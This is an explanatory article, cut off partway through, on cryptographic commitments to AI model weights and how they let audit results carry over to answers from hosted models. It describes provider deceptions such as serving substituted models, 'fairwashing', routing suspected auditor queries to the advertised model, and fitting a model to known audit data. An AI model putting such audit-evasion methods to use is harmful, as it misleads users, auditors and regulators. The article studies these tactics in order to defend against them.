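# Binding commitments to AI model weights, and why audits of served models depend on them

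## Digests, commitments and the question of which model answered

A commitment to an AI model is a short public value that fixes the model's weights, the numbers the network learned in training. A company can publish one before an outside auditor tests the model. Anyone who later receives a set of weights can check it against the published value to find out whether the auditor tested those same weights. Cryptographers have worked with commitments since the early 1980s, at first for small things such as a coin toss between people in different places. Committing to whole models is a newer idea, which arose because people now use large models mostly over a network, on somebody else's computers.

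A user of such a service sends a question to the provider, the company that runs the model, and names the model that should answer. The text that comes back doesn't show which weights produced it. The reply may also include a model name, but the provider controls that field. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists forging the name among the ways a hosted model can differ from the advertised one.

*Model substitution* means answering with a different model from the one claimed. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to detect it, lists an older release, a smaller sibling and a model from another family as typical stand-ins. A provider can also make a subtler substitution by running a lower-precision copy, in which each weight takes up 8 or 4 bits instead of the original 16, or a fine-tuned variant, which is the original after extra training. The motive is mostly money, because smaller models and lower-precision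 copies need less hardware while the customer still pays the advertised price. A provider can also substitute on only a fraction of requests, which saves less but can't be noticed from any single reply.

Some of the variation involves no deception. On OpenRouter, the marketplace that *API-TAIL* sampled, some hosts of a model advertise 16-bit or 8-bit weights, others don't state a precision, and a few serve 4-bit weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in a way customers can verify, adds that an accidental misconfiguration can silently make a model worse.

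It is hard to know how often providers deliberately substitute one model for another. Some of the clearest figures come from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount or in countries without official access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them, where an endpoint is one model offered by one service. Eleven endpoints failed a check against the advertised model's statistical fingerprint, and another three were suspiciously far from it. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and they draw no conclusion about the other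 14 services. Individuals without a verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services, so the results are also a poor guide to what large official providers do.

An audit is useful to users only if they get the model the auditor tested, and a provider with something to hide has a reason to give them a different one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider shows the auditor an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. *Ventor-QTest* describes an automated version: the provider guesses which requests come from an auditor, sends those to the model it claims to serve, and routes other traffic to a cheaper or altered one. Statistical tests on the replies detect some substitutions, but a provider that can recognise the tests has a good chance of passing them.

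The provider first commits publicly to a specific set of weights, then has to show that each answer came from them, so users don't have to guess the model from its answers.

### From a weights file to a digest

A trained model is stored on disk as one or more weights files, which hold a very long list of numbers and some information about how they fit together. The smallest model in Tinfoil's benchmarks, Gemma 3 270M, takes up 549 MB, or about 2 bytes for each of its 270 million weights, while GPT-OSS-120B takes up 183 GB and Kimi K2 takes up 554 GB. Tinfoil's worked example is a 140 GB model, the size of 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each. Most users could not run a model that large and would struggle even to store it, so they can't realistically compare two copies number by number.

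A *hash function* avoids this problem. It is a fixed public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string, called the *digest*. The same data gives the same digest on every computer. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification, lists seven such functions. One of them, SHA-256, accepts any input shorter than 2^64 bits (a 140 GB file has about 2^40) and returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing even one bit of the file will almost certainly change the digest.

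NIST calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that has a given digest, or to find two different messages with the same digest. A 32-byte string can take 2^256 different values, and there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion possible 140 GB files, so many files must share a digest. But with a good hash function, no realistic amount of computing will find two that do.

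### Committing and opening

Publishing the digest of a weights file is the simplest kind of *commitment*. A commitment has two phases, as in a sealed bid for a house. In the commit phase, a buyer writes down a figure, seals it in an envelope and gives the envelope to the estate agent. In the open phase, once all the bids are in, the agent opens the envelope and reads the figure. The commitment is *hiding* because the agent cannot read the figure early and tip off a rival, and *binding* because the buyer cannot change it after hearing what the others bid.

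Fiore (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning*, a lecture on cryptographic checks for AI models, puts the same thing in symbols. The committer takes a value x and a random number r, computes

```
cm = Com(ck, x; r)
```

and publishes cm. Here ck is a public setting that everyone shares. To open the commitment, the committer reveals x and r, and the other side recomputes the right-hand side and sees whether it equals cm. For a model, x is the weights. The provider publishes cm, later hands the weights to the auditor, and the auditor recomputes.

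The random number keeps x hidden. Without it, anyone could test a guess about x by computing the commitment to that guess and comparing the two. A plain digest has no random number, so strictly speaking it does not hide anything. This is useful for openly published models because, as Tinfoil points out, anyone can download the same release, compute its digest and compare it with the one the server reports. The digest of a secret model leaks little, since nobody is going to guess 140 GB of unpublished numbers. But if a provider's "proprietary" model were an exact copy of a public one, anyone could discover this by comparing the digests.

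An audit depends much more on binding than on hiding. If binding fails, the provider can hold two models that both match the published value, and the audit result applies to only one of them. The provider may lose a trade secret if hiding fails, but the auditor's findings remain true. Fiore makes the same distinction, attributing the privacy of the weights to hiding and a proof that leaks nothing. Binding, together with proofs that a cheat cannot fake, supports the integrity of each answer and the assurance that every client is served the same model. Anchuri and colleagues include binding in their definition of a protocol for checking a model's answers because, they argue, the definition would not be meaningful without it.

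### Checking one block of a large file

If the provider hashes the whole file at once, a verifier needs all 140 GB to check any part of it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this problem. To build one, the provider cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes those hashes together in groups, level by level, until one is left. The last hash, called the *root*, serves as the digest of the whole file.

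The IETF, the body that writes technical standards for the internet, gives exact formulas in its specification for public logs of website certificates. Take a file of four blocks, d0 to d3. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. Then:

```
a0 = H(00 ‖ d0)        a1 = H(00 ‖ d1)
a2 = H(00 ‖ d2)        a3 = H(00 ‖ d3)

b0 = H(01 ‖ a0 ‖ a1)   b1 = H(01 ‖ a2 ‖ a3)

root = H(01 ‖ b0 ‖ b1)
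```

The single bytes 00 and 01 mark whether the rest of the input is a block of data or a pair of hashes. The specification requires them for security, because without them a pair of hashes could pass for a block.

Now suppose a verifier has only the root and wants to check block d2. The provider sends d2 and two hashes, a3 and b0. The verifier computes

```
a2'   = H(00 ‖ d2)
b1'   = H(01 ‖ a2' ‖ a3)
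root' = H(01 ‖ b0 ‖ b1')
```

and accepts the block if root' equals the published root. The verifier has to know the block's position, since that decides which hash goes on the left, but never sees d0, d1 or d3. The block and the two hashes that come with it are an *opening* of the commitment at one position.

If the provider had altered d2, a2' would be different, and so would b1' and root'. The provider could try to repair the mismatch by sending a false a3 or b0, but that would work only if two different inputs to H gave the same output somewhere along the path. The hash function is meant to make finding such a pair infeasible.

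The saving grows with the file. Tinfoil uses 4 KB blocks, so a 140 GB model has about 34 million of them. In a tree that joins hashes in pairs, like the one above, any block is at most 26 joins from the root, so a verifier can check it with the 32-byte root and at most 26 other hashes (832 bytes). Tinfoil's tree joins up to 128 hashes at a time, so a block in a model of this size is only four joins from the root. This tree adds about 0.8% to the storage. Packaging the 554 GB Kimi K2, including hashing, took just under thirteen and a half minutes, and the provider has to do it only once.

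### From the file to the answer

A Merkle root lets a verifier check what is in a file, but a user also needs evidence that the file was used to compute the answer they received. Special hardware can provide this evidence. An *enclave* is an isolated part of a computer, built so that even the machine's operator cannot alter what runs inside. *Attestation* is a statement, signed by the hardware, about the software and data that the enclave started with. A paper on confidential inference from the AI company Anthropic describes it as signed proof that the enclave is running the expected code. The weights usually load from disk after the enclave starts, so a basic attestation does not cover them. Tinfoil therefore has the hardware sign the Merkle root, along with the code that checks every disk read against it.

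The other way is a *proof of inference*, a cryptographic proof that an output follows from the committed weights and a given input. In Fiore's notation, the provider proves both that Y = F(X, W), meaning that running the model on input X with weights W gives the answer Y, and that cm = Com(W), meaning that the same weights match the published commitment. The provider can reuse one commitment for every request. In the system that *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes, which proves randomly chosen parts of the computation, the provider commits to the weights only once, at registration.

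Suppose a provider produces two weights files, W and W′, with the same digest. The provider gives W to the auditor, who tests it, finds nothing wrong and publishes the result next to the digest. The provider then loads W′ onto the servers. If an enclave checks the file against the digest, the check passes, because W′ has the same digest as W. A proof of inference also passes, because the answer was produced by running W′ and W′ matches the commitment. The user can therefore run every available check and still be reading the output of a model that the auditor never saw.

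## What it means for a model commitment to be binding

The fraud with W and W′ works only if the provider can produce two different models with the same digest. Cryptographers rule this out with a definition in the form of a game, which specifies exactly what a cheat would have to do and requires that nobody can do it except by extraordinary luck. Anchuri and colleagues wrote such a game for AI models in March 2026.

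### The binding game

The game has two players. The *adversary* is any program that tries to cheat, and the *challenger* follows the rules and keeps score.

1. The challenger runs GenParams, which produces the public settings pp, and hands pp to the adversary.
2. The adversary outputs two models, M and M′.
3. The challenger runs CommitToModel on each model and gets the digests cm and cm′.
4. The adversary wins if M and M′ are different and cm and cm′ are the same.

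The commitment is binding if every efficient adversary has at most a negligible chance of winning. In symbols:

```
Pr[ M ≠ M′ and cm = cm′ :
      pp      ← GenParams(1^λ)
      (M, M′) ← A(pp)
      cm      ← CommitToModel(pp, M)
      cm′     ← CommitToModel(pp, M′) ]   ≤   negl(λ)
```

Pr[ X : Y ] is the chance that X holds once the steps in Y have run. The arrow gives the result of running what is on its right the name on its left, and A is the adversary. The *security parameter* λ is a whole number that sets how hard the scheme should be to break. In a hash-based scheme, for example, a larger λ can mean a longer digest. The notation 1^λ means a string of λ ones. Cryptographers measure a program's running time against the length of its input, and this convention gives every program an input λ symbols long. Only GenParams and the adversary may make random choices, so CommitToModel always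 returns the same digest for the same pp and model.

*Vector Commitments and their Applications* (Catalano and Fiore, 2013) gives the standard definitions of "efficient" and "negligible". An efficient program may use randomness, and its running time stays below some polynomial in λ, such as λ^3 or 50λ^8. A negligible function shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. So 2^-λ is negligible and 1/λ^10 is not, even though 1/λ^10 is smaller at λ = 50. From λ = 59 onwards 2^-λ is smaller, and at λ = 256 it is 2^-256, while 1/λ^10 is 2^-80.

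Repeated attempts don't help an efficient adversary, because it has time for only a polynomial number of them, and a polynomial number of negligible chances still adds up to a negligible chance. What counts as efficient also depends on the kind of computer. In *Computationally binding quantum commitments*, Unruh (2015) proposed a separate definition of binding for adversaries with quantum computers and gave evidence that hash functions like SHA-3 can meet it.

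The definition doesn't quite fit SHA-256, because λ is supposed to grow and SHA-256 has only one digest length. Pomcor's *Mapping a Formal Definition of Collision Resistance to Existing Implementations* (2019) points out that textbook definitions suit keyed hash functions, where a key selects one function from a large family, and that they require keys of unlimited length, which nobody can implement. Theorists use a key because any single fixed hash function has some pair of colliding files, and a program that prints that pair wins the game. The definition covers every possible program, including this one, even though nobody knows the pair and so nobody knows how to write the program. If GenParams picks a fresh random key for each game, a pair memorised for one key is useless for nearly all the others.

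With plain SHA-256, the public parameters pp contain little more than the name of the function. Binding then means that nobody knows a method for finding a collision with a feasible amount of computing. An auditor who publishes a SHA-256 digest relies on this claim, though it is less tidy than the formal statement.

### Collisions exist, but nobody can find them

There are far more possible 140 GB files than digests. If the files were spread evenly, each of the 2^256 digests would belong to 2^1,119,999,999,744 files. Because there are only 2^256 digests, any 2^256 + 1 different files must include at least two with the same digest (the pigeonhole principle).

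Nearly all of those files are noise, but collisions also exist among working models. Setting the last bit of each of 257 weights to either 0 or 1 in a 70-billion-weight model gives 2^257 nearly identical models. That is twice the number of possible digests, so some of these models must share a digest.

An adversary with unlimited time could always win the binding game by hashing files until two digests matched, so the definition covers only efficient adversaries. Cryptographers call a commitment that meets this definition *computationally* binding.

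Berman, Degwekar and colleagues (2017) study a weaker kind of hash function, for which it may be easy to find two strings with the same digest but is hard to find some larger number that all share one. A plain digest from such a function would be useless for audits, because a dishonest provider needs only two models with the same digest to cheat.

A *perfectly* binding commitment has no colliding pairs, so even unlimited computing power can't find one. Such commitments have to be long, because each model needs a value that no other model shares, and that takes at least as many values as there are models. To cover all possible 140 GB files, almost all of the values would have to be about 140 GB long. If real weights compress well, the commitments could be shorter, but only by as much as the weights compress.

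The simplest perfectly binding commitment is to publish the weights file itself. A provider that wants to keep the weights secret could instead publish an encrypted copy, using a scheme in which each ciphertext decrypts to only one file. The encrypted copy would be only computationally hiding, because no commitment can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding. If a published value could equally well have come from any model, openings to other models must exist.

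A SHA-256 digest is over four billion times shorter than the 140 GB file, but its users have to trust that nobody can find a collision.

### From two models to a hash collision

Winning the binding game against a single hash of the whole file means finding a collision, by definition. Showing the same for a Merkle tree takes a short proof, because the root is computed from millions of separate hashes.

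Suppose M and M′ are different models with the same root. The provider has turned each into a string of data, cut the string into n blocks and built a tree, as in the four-block example above.

1. The models are different, so their strings are different, so at least one block is different. Call its position i, and call the two versions d and d′.
2. Compare H(00 ‖ d) with H(00 ‖ d′). If they are equal, two different inputs have given the same hash, and that is a collision.
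3. If they are not equal, go up to the join above. Its input includes the hash from step 2, in the same place in both trees, so the two inputs to this join differ. If its outputs are equal, that is a collision. If not, go up again.
4. At the root the two outputs are equal, because the models share a root. So somewhere on the way up, at the root at the latest, different inputs gave the same output.

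In the four-block tree, suppose only d2 differs. If a2 and a2′ are equal, the collision is between the two versions of d2. If they differ but b1 and b1′ are equal, the collision is between 01 ‖ a2 ‖ a3 and 01 ‖ a2′ ‖ a3. Otherwise the collision is at the root.

Cryptographers call this kind of argument a *reduction*. It turns any program that wins the binding game into one that finds collisions in H, with the same chance of success and little extra work. For a 140 GB model, building the tree takes about 68 million hashes, and the climb in steps 2 to 4 needs at most 27 comparisons. Finding two models with the same root is therefore infeasible if finding a collision in H is infeasible.

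The proof works for any hash function with a fixed output length. *Sentry* (2025), a system that authenticates models by hashing them on graphics processors, lets the operator build its trees with SHA-256, BLAKE2b or SHA-3. How strongly each digest binds therefore depends on the function the operator picks.

A similar reduction applies to SHA-256, which feeds a long input piece by piece through a small function with a fixed input size, a design known as Merkle–Damgård. Lecture notes from Purdue University prove that any collision in the full function gives a collision in the small one, even when the colliding inputs have different lengths. Nobody has proved that the small function resists collisions, but people trust it because cryptanalysts have attacked it for years without finding a collision.

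### Conditions on the encoding and the tree

Step 1 of the proof goes from "the models are different" to "their strings are different". This inference holds only if the *encoding*, the rule that turns a model into a string, never gives two different models the same string. An encoding that leaves something out can break binding even if the hash function has no weakness.

If the hash covers only the raw bytes of the weights, a provider can present the same bytes as either of two models. Six numbers in a row could be a table with two rows of three or three rows of two, and a network computes different things with each. The number format can also be ambiguous. The two bytes 3F80 stand for 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, but for 1.875 in the older 16-bit format, float16.

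*TAO* (2025), a system for checking the computations of neural networks, has an encoding that deals with both cases. It sorts the parameters by name, then hashes the raw bytes of each block of parameters together with the number format, the shape of the table and the stride (how the numbers are laid out in memory). A separate Merkle tree covers the graph of the network's operations. The sorting mainly guards against the opposite error, in which one model gets two digests because two programs saved its parameters in a different order. This wouldn't help a cheat, but it could make an honest provider fail the check.

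The proof also assumes that both strings have the same number of blocks, n. The exact length also matters, because if a program pads the last block with zeros and doesn't record the true length, a file that ends partway through a block gets the same digest as that file with a zero byte added. Merkle–Damgård hashing avoids this by adding the input's length at the end. In the IETF's tree, the number of blocks determines the tree's shape, and checking a single block requires both that number and the block's position. The verifier should get the number from the same place as the root. If the provider could state a new number with every block, "position 2" could mean different places in the tree, and two different blocks could pass the check for that position without a hash collision.

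Last, the tree has to distinguish blocks from joins. Without the bytes 00 and 01, the root of the four-block tree would be H(b0 ‖ b1). A different file, whose only block is the 64-byte string b0 ‖ b1, would have the same root. This requires no collision in H, because both roots are hashes of the same input. Comparing lengths doesn't always expose the swap. In Tinfoil's tree, 128 hashes of 32 bytes total 4,096 bytes, the size of a data block.

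Either the markers or the fixed length is enough for the whole-model proof. If everyone knows n, the climb always compares blocks with blocks and joins with joins, so the proof doesn't need markers. With markers, the proof works even for files of different lengths, because a block's input and a join's input differ in the first byte. The IETF designed its tree for logs that keep growing, whereas a model's size doesn't change after the commitment. But a verifier who checks single blocks still has to know the model's size, so it makes sense to have both.

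Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of these questions by defining a model as a string of fixed length in their formal appendix. Their general construction commits to "a string representation" of the model. Anyone building a real system has to choose that representation and decide what counts as the same model.

### Commitments with a random number

CommitToModel is deterministic, but other work on auditing uses randomised commitments. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. The company wants to keep the model secret, and its customers want to know that it still uses the one that passed the audit. The company can publish com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the model and ρ is a random string. A simple way to compute com is to hash the two together, as H(m ‖ ρ). *IMMACULATE*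 (Guo, Qu et al., 2026), which presents a framework for auditing language models behind an API, describes the same construction.

The binding game changes slightly:

```
Pr[ com = Commit(m; ρ)  and  com = Commit(m′; ρ′)  and  m ≠ m′ :
      (com, m, m′, ρ, ρ′) ← A(1^λ) ]     is negligible in λ
```

The adversary now chooses the random strings as well as the models. An honest provider picks ρ at random, but a dishonest one may not, so the commitment has to be binding for any choice of ρ.

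For H(m ‖ ρ), binding again follows from collision resistance, provided m and ρ have fixed lengths, as they do in Luck and colleagues' construction. If the lengths could vary, a provider could move the boundary and count the last few bytes of the model as part of the random string. The resulting model m′ would differ from m, but the combined string and its hash would stay the same. With fixed lengths, different models always give different combined strings, so two different models with the same commitment would give a collision in H. Hiding requires a further assumption about H, because a collision-resistant function can still leak part of its input.

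Using randomness in the commitment also has practical drawbacks. If two companies run the same open model, nobody can tell this from their commitments. And a provider that loses the random value ρ can no longer open its commitment.

### Binding each weight to its position

The 2026 game is about whole models, but many checks look at only a few weights. In the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the verifier asks for the weights along a random path through the network and never sees the rest. Such a verifier needs to know that the weight it receives for position i is the only one the provider could have sent.

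Catalano and Fiore call this *position binding*. It is the security requirement for a *vector commitment*, a commitment to an ordered list of values that the committer can open one position at a time. They write C for the commitment, and Λ for the proof that comes with an opened value. For a Merkle tree, Λ is the short list of neighbouring hashes. VC.Ver, the procedure that checks an opening, returns 1 if it accepts. Leaving out pp where it is clear, the game is:

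```
Pr[ VC.Ver(C, m, i, Λ) = 1  and  VC.Ver(C, m′, i, Λ′) = 1  and  m ≠ m′ :
      (C, m, m′, i, Λ, Λ′) ← A(pp) ]     is negligible
```

Here m and m′ are single entries, such as one weight or one block of weights. The adversary wins by producing two different values for the same position that both pass the check.

Position binding implies binding for the whole model. If two different models had the same digest, they would differ at some position i. The provider could open that position honestly for each model, and both openings would pass, violating position binding. Anchuri and colleagues rely on this when they state that their model digest is binding because the underlying vector commitment is. The converse is false, because a scheme could compute digests that bind the whole model but use an opening check that accepts any value.

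For Merkle trees, the climb from the earlier proof works almost unchanged. Decentralized Thoughts (2020), a research blog, sketches it for a user who stores many files on a server and keeps only the root. If a different file at the same position passed the check, there would be a collision in H. The two openings may come with different neighbouring hashes, but both follow the same path up to C, so somewhere on that path different inputs to H gave the same output. Fixing a block of 2,048 two-byte weights at its position also fixes every weight inside it.

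Papers use these terms differently. Anchuri and colleagues, in their appendix, use "binding" for what Catalano and Fiore call position binding, and keep "position binding" for a narrower property, namely that nobody can open position i to a false value if the commitment was computed honestly. Catalano and Fiore also required the size of an opening to be independent of the length of the list, which excludes Merkle trees. A later paper by Catalano, Fiore and colleagues mentions a relaxed version that allows logarithmic growth and so includes them. In a binary Merkle tree, doubling the size of a model adds only one 32-byte hash to each opening.

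### When the provider supplies the commitment

In the 2026 game, the adversary outputs two models and the challenger computes both digests correctly, so the adversary never supplies a digest itself. Anchuri and colleagues also use a correct digest when they define what it means to catch a wrong answer, and their protocol assumes that the published digest was "correctly computed at the end of the training phase". This assumption is reasonable if the developer who trained the model is honest and the suspect is a separate company that hosts it. But the developer and the host are often the same company. In *IMMACULATE*, for instance, the model's owner publishes the commitment.

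Whether this matters depends on how the verifier checks an opening. If the verifier gets the whole model and recomputes the digest, a false digest gains the provider nothing. A value that isn't the digest of any model will never match, and a provider that finds a value matching two models has won the original game. But a false digest can help the provider when the verifier sees only parts of the model. For example, a scheme could put a 0 in front of every honest digest and accept any opening when the published value starts with 1. No honest digest starts with 1, so the scheme is binding under the 2026 definition, but a dishonest provider could still publish a value that starts with 1 and open it to any weights.

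Catalano and Fiore's game fixes this by letting the adversary choose the commitment. A Merkle tree passes this stricter test if the verifier knows the tree's size, because nothing in the climb from leaf to root depends on where the root came from. Someone honest must still generate the parameters, pp. Some commitments not built from hashes have a *trapdoor*, a secret that, as Catalano and Fiore put it, allows its holder to "completely destroy the binding property", and a provider that generated pp itself could keep that secret. SHA-256 doesn't carry this risk because it has no secret parameters.

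Even position binding guarantees only that the provider can show at most one value for each position, and there may be positions where it can show none. A provider could build a root from a tree that is partly junk and be unable to open anything in that part. The verifier in Anchuri and colleagues' protocol rejects when an opening fails, so the provider would fail any check that landed on the junk. But an auditor who had opened only a sample of blocks couldn't conclude that the root committed to a complete model.

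An auditor who may see the weights can easily fix this by computing the digest from the weights it tests, using the agreed encoding. The auditor then publishes that digest, or refuses to sign the provider's if the two don't match; Luck and colleagues mention that the auditor may sign the commitment. Users then have to check answers against the exact digest the auditor published or signed. The IETF warns that a misbehaving log can show different clients inconsistent versions of itself, and a provider could likewise try to show different users different digests.

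If the weights must stay secret, the provider has to prove that it knows a complete model that fits the commitment. In the audits that Luck and colleagues analyse, the provider proves that the model inside the published commitment meets the audit's criterion. These audits require a proof system with *knowledge soundness*, which means roughly that a provider can't convince the auditor without having such a model and its random string. Binding then ensures that the provider can't later open the same commitment to a different model.

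## How an audit result is carried over to a served answer

Suppose an auditor tests a model in March and a user receives an answer in June. The auditor never saw that answer, and the user wasn't there for the audit. What connects them is a digest, d, which appears both in the audit report and in the evidence that comes with the answer. The reasoning from one to the other has three premises:

1. The audit ran on a model with digest d.
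2. This answer came from a model with digest d.
3. Only one known model has digest d.

It follows that the answer came from the model the auditor tested.

The third premise is limited to known files because other files with the same digest exist, but a provider can't run one that nobody has found. A file counts as known even if only the provider has found it, which makes this premise harder to support than the others. A signed report can support the claim about the audit, and an attestation can support the claim about the answer, but no document can show that the provider has no second file with the same digest, so the user has to rely on the commitment being binding.

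### An example with two models

A lender scores loan applications with a secret model that has only three weights, and approves every application that scores above zero. It publishes a digest of the model, but uses a hopeless hash function, which simply adds up the weights. The lender has two models:

| | Income | Debts | Neighbourhood | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given to the auditor | 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
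| Model used on applicants | 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |

The auditor changes the neighbourhood on thousands of test applications, finds that no score changes, and signs a report that the model with digest 2 ignores where people live. Two people then apply, each with an income of 4 and debts of 2, but one lives in a neighbourhood rated 1 and the other in one rated −1. The audited model would give both 5 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 14 and approve both loans. The model in use gives the first applicant 8 − 6 + 3 = 5 and the second 8 − 6 − 3 = −1, so the second is refused.

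The refused applicant checks the auditor's signature, and it is genuine. An enclave's attestation confirms that a model with digest 2 computed the score, and a proof of inference confirms that some set of weights with digest 2 gives the application a score of −1. All of this is true, but the score came from a different model with the same digest as the audited one.

More checks of this kind, such as a second auditor or a better enclave, wouldn't help, because they would only produce another true statement about "a model with digest 2". Anchuri and colleagues describe the weight commitment as the "ground truth" about the model, but here two models match it.

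### A working system

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that follows this reasoning closely. It is meant for cases where the provider won't hand over its weights, the auditor won't show the provider its test questions, and the computer belongs to a cloud company. Both sides first check an attestation that an enclave is running the agreed public code, then send their encrypted material to the enclave.

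In an optional *prepare* step, the enclave makes a smaller, lower-precision copy of the model. It hashes the full model and the copy, then publishes a signed statement that links the two digests.

In the *audit* step, the provider uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test code and test data. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox so that malicious code in either upload can't interfere with the rest of the system. It reduces the test output to a single result, R, signs the digest of the model together with a digest of the tests, and publishes the signed statement and R in a public log. According to the paper's text, the signature also covers R, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the two digests. A real system would have to sign R, since otherwise somebody could publish a better score next to a genuine statement.

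The *inference* step serves users. A fresh enclave downloads the earlier statements from the log, the provider uploads a model M, and the enclave compares digests:

```
if HASH(M) ≠ A.MODEL_HASH then
    TERMINATE_ENCLAVE()
```

The user sends an encrypted prompt only if the digest of the model the provider uploads matches that of the audited model. The enclave then returns the answer with a signature over the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and R. A user who gets a harmful answer can take it and the signature to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

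The enclave in the inference step has no copy of the audited model, so it can only compare digests. If it were given a different model with the same digest, it would sign a statement that this model had received the score R. Schnabl and colleagues therefore require a hash function that is collision resistant as well as pre-image resistant (nobody can find an input that gives a chosen digest).

The prepare step also weakens the argument. Some enclaves can't hold the full model, so the design allows a provider to have a smaller copy audited, serve the full model, and treat the audit as a valid approximation. The audited and served digests then differ, and the log records only how the copy was made. Hashes can't establish whether the two models behave alike, so that has to be tested empirically.

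The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model without an enclave and on a graphics processor (GPU).

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
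| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With 500 questions, chance typically moves an accuracy near 50% by about two points, so the differences among the 4-bit runs mean little. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher than the one in the enclave, which the paper attributes to precision and to how much text the model could take in at once. Much of the gap comes from answers the software couldn't parse. Without those, the enclave model's accuracy was 57.4%.

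In the paper's table, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference and was about 110 times slower. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost matches the four-core run without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). Most of the difference comes from running the model on ordinary processors, since the enclave only about doubled the cost. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an H100, a GPU that supports enclaves. With 64 requests at once, using the enclave reduced throughput by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. Cost is therefore no longer a serious objection for a model that fits on one such GPU.

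### From the audit data to other data

An audit result can be worth very little even if the audit did run on a model with digest d. Luck and colleagues found that a provider who knows the test data beforehand can commit to a model that scores over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same source, even though the commitment and all the proofs are valid.

Their remedy is to have the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws the test data at random. The provider then proves, without revealing the weights, that the committed model meets the criterion on that data.

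The order matters because of how sampling works. Once the model is fixed, the test questions are like a random poll of all the questions it might face, and a poll of n questions is rarely far off. If δ is the margin the auditor allows, then

```
chance that the poll is off by more than δ   ≤   2e^(−2nδ²)
```

With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, the right-hand side is 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. Suppose the auditor tolerates a 5% error rate and passes any model that gets at most 7% of the test questions wrong. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will almost always pass, and one with a true error rate above 9% will almost never pass. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many questions for the same confidence.

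The calculation is valid only if the provider cannot choose the model after seeing the questions, so the audit itself depends on binding, even before anyone carries its result over to a user. A provider that could open its commitment to a new model could wait for the questions, fit a model to them, and claim to have committed to it all along. The security proof by Luck and colleagues relies on binding to rule this out.

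The main burden of the remedy is gathering fresh data, because an audit usually reveals its questions to the provider and the auditor can't safely reuse them. The alternatives are to hide the questions with more cryptography or to audit continuously on users' own queries. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine earlier proposals for this kind of audit and found that most either don't specify when the provider sees the test data or accept the provider's model or training data without verifying it. The enclave of Schnabl and colleagues hides the data from the provider during the audit, but the prototype's benchmarks are public, so a provider could have studied them long before.

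Even with fresh data, the guarantee covers only the kind of data the auditor sampled. An auditor of an insurer's model can draw from past claims, but it is much less clear which questions would represent how people use a general chatbot.

### Evidence that the committed weights gave the answer

A user also needs evidence that the answer came from a model with digest d, and a record alone isn't enough. One popular idea is to store each model, input and output on a blockchain, where nobody can alter the record afterwards. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that such a record doesn't prove that the output came from running that model. The provider could have entered false data in the first place.

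The evidence has to cover the computation, which with an enclave means a signed statement that ties together the digest, the prompt and the answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that hashes the weights with SHA-256 once, when it starts, and reuses the digest for every answer. A later signature ties that digest to the input, the output and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any input). It also covers a number that the verifier supplies, so the provider can't reuse an old statement.

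Hashing the weights once, at startup, saves a lot of work, but the digest then describes the weights only at that moment. A user who gets an answer a week later relies on the enclave to have protected the weights in memory since startup. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose whose signature to believe. But a break in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the test data.

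A proof of inference needs no trusted hardware, but Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. Some systems save work by checking only randomly chosen weights or requests, so they may catch cheating but do not verify every answer.

### One digest for everyone

The argument also assumes that the auditor and the user mean the same string by d. If users check for the auditor's signature, the provider can't show them a digest the auditor hasn't signed, but it may have several genuine reports. It could have ten versions of a model audited on different tests, all under one name, and show each customer only the most flattering report for the version that customer gets. It could also keep showing a report that the auditor has withdrawn. A customer who sees one report at a time can't detect either practice.

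A public *append-only log* makes this much harder to hide. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the IETF specification for logs of website certificates, notes that the mechanism would work for any binary data. For models, an entry could contain the model's name, its digest and the audit result.

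The entries are the blocks of a Merkle tree, and the operator signs the root each time it publishes a new version. An *inclusion proof*, which is the same thing as an opening of one block, shows that an entry is in the log. A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the log had four entries, with root k, and now has seven. The operator sends one hash, l, which covers the three new entries. Anyone who kept k can compute

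```
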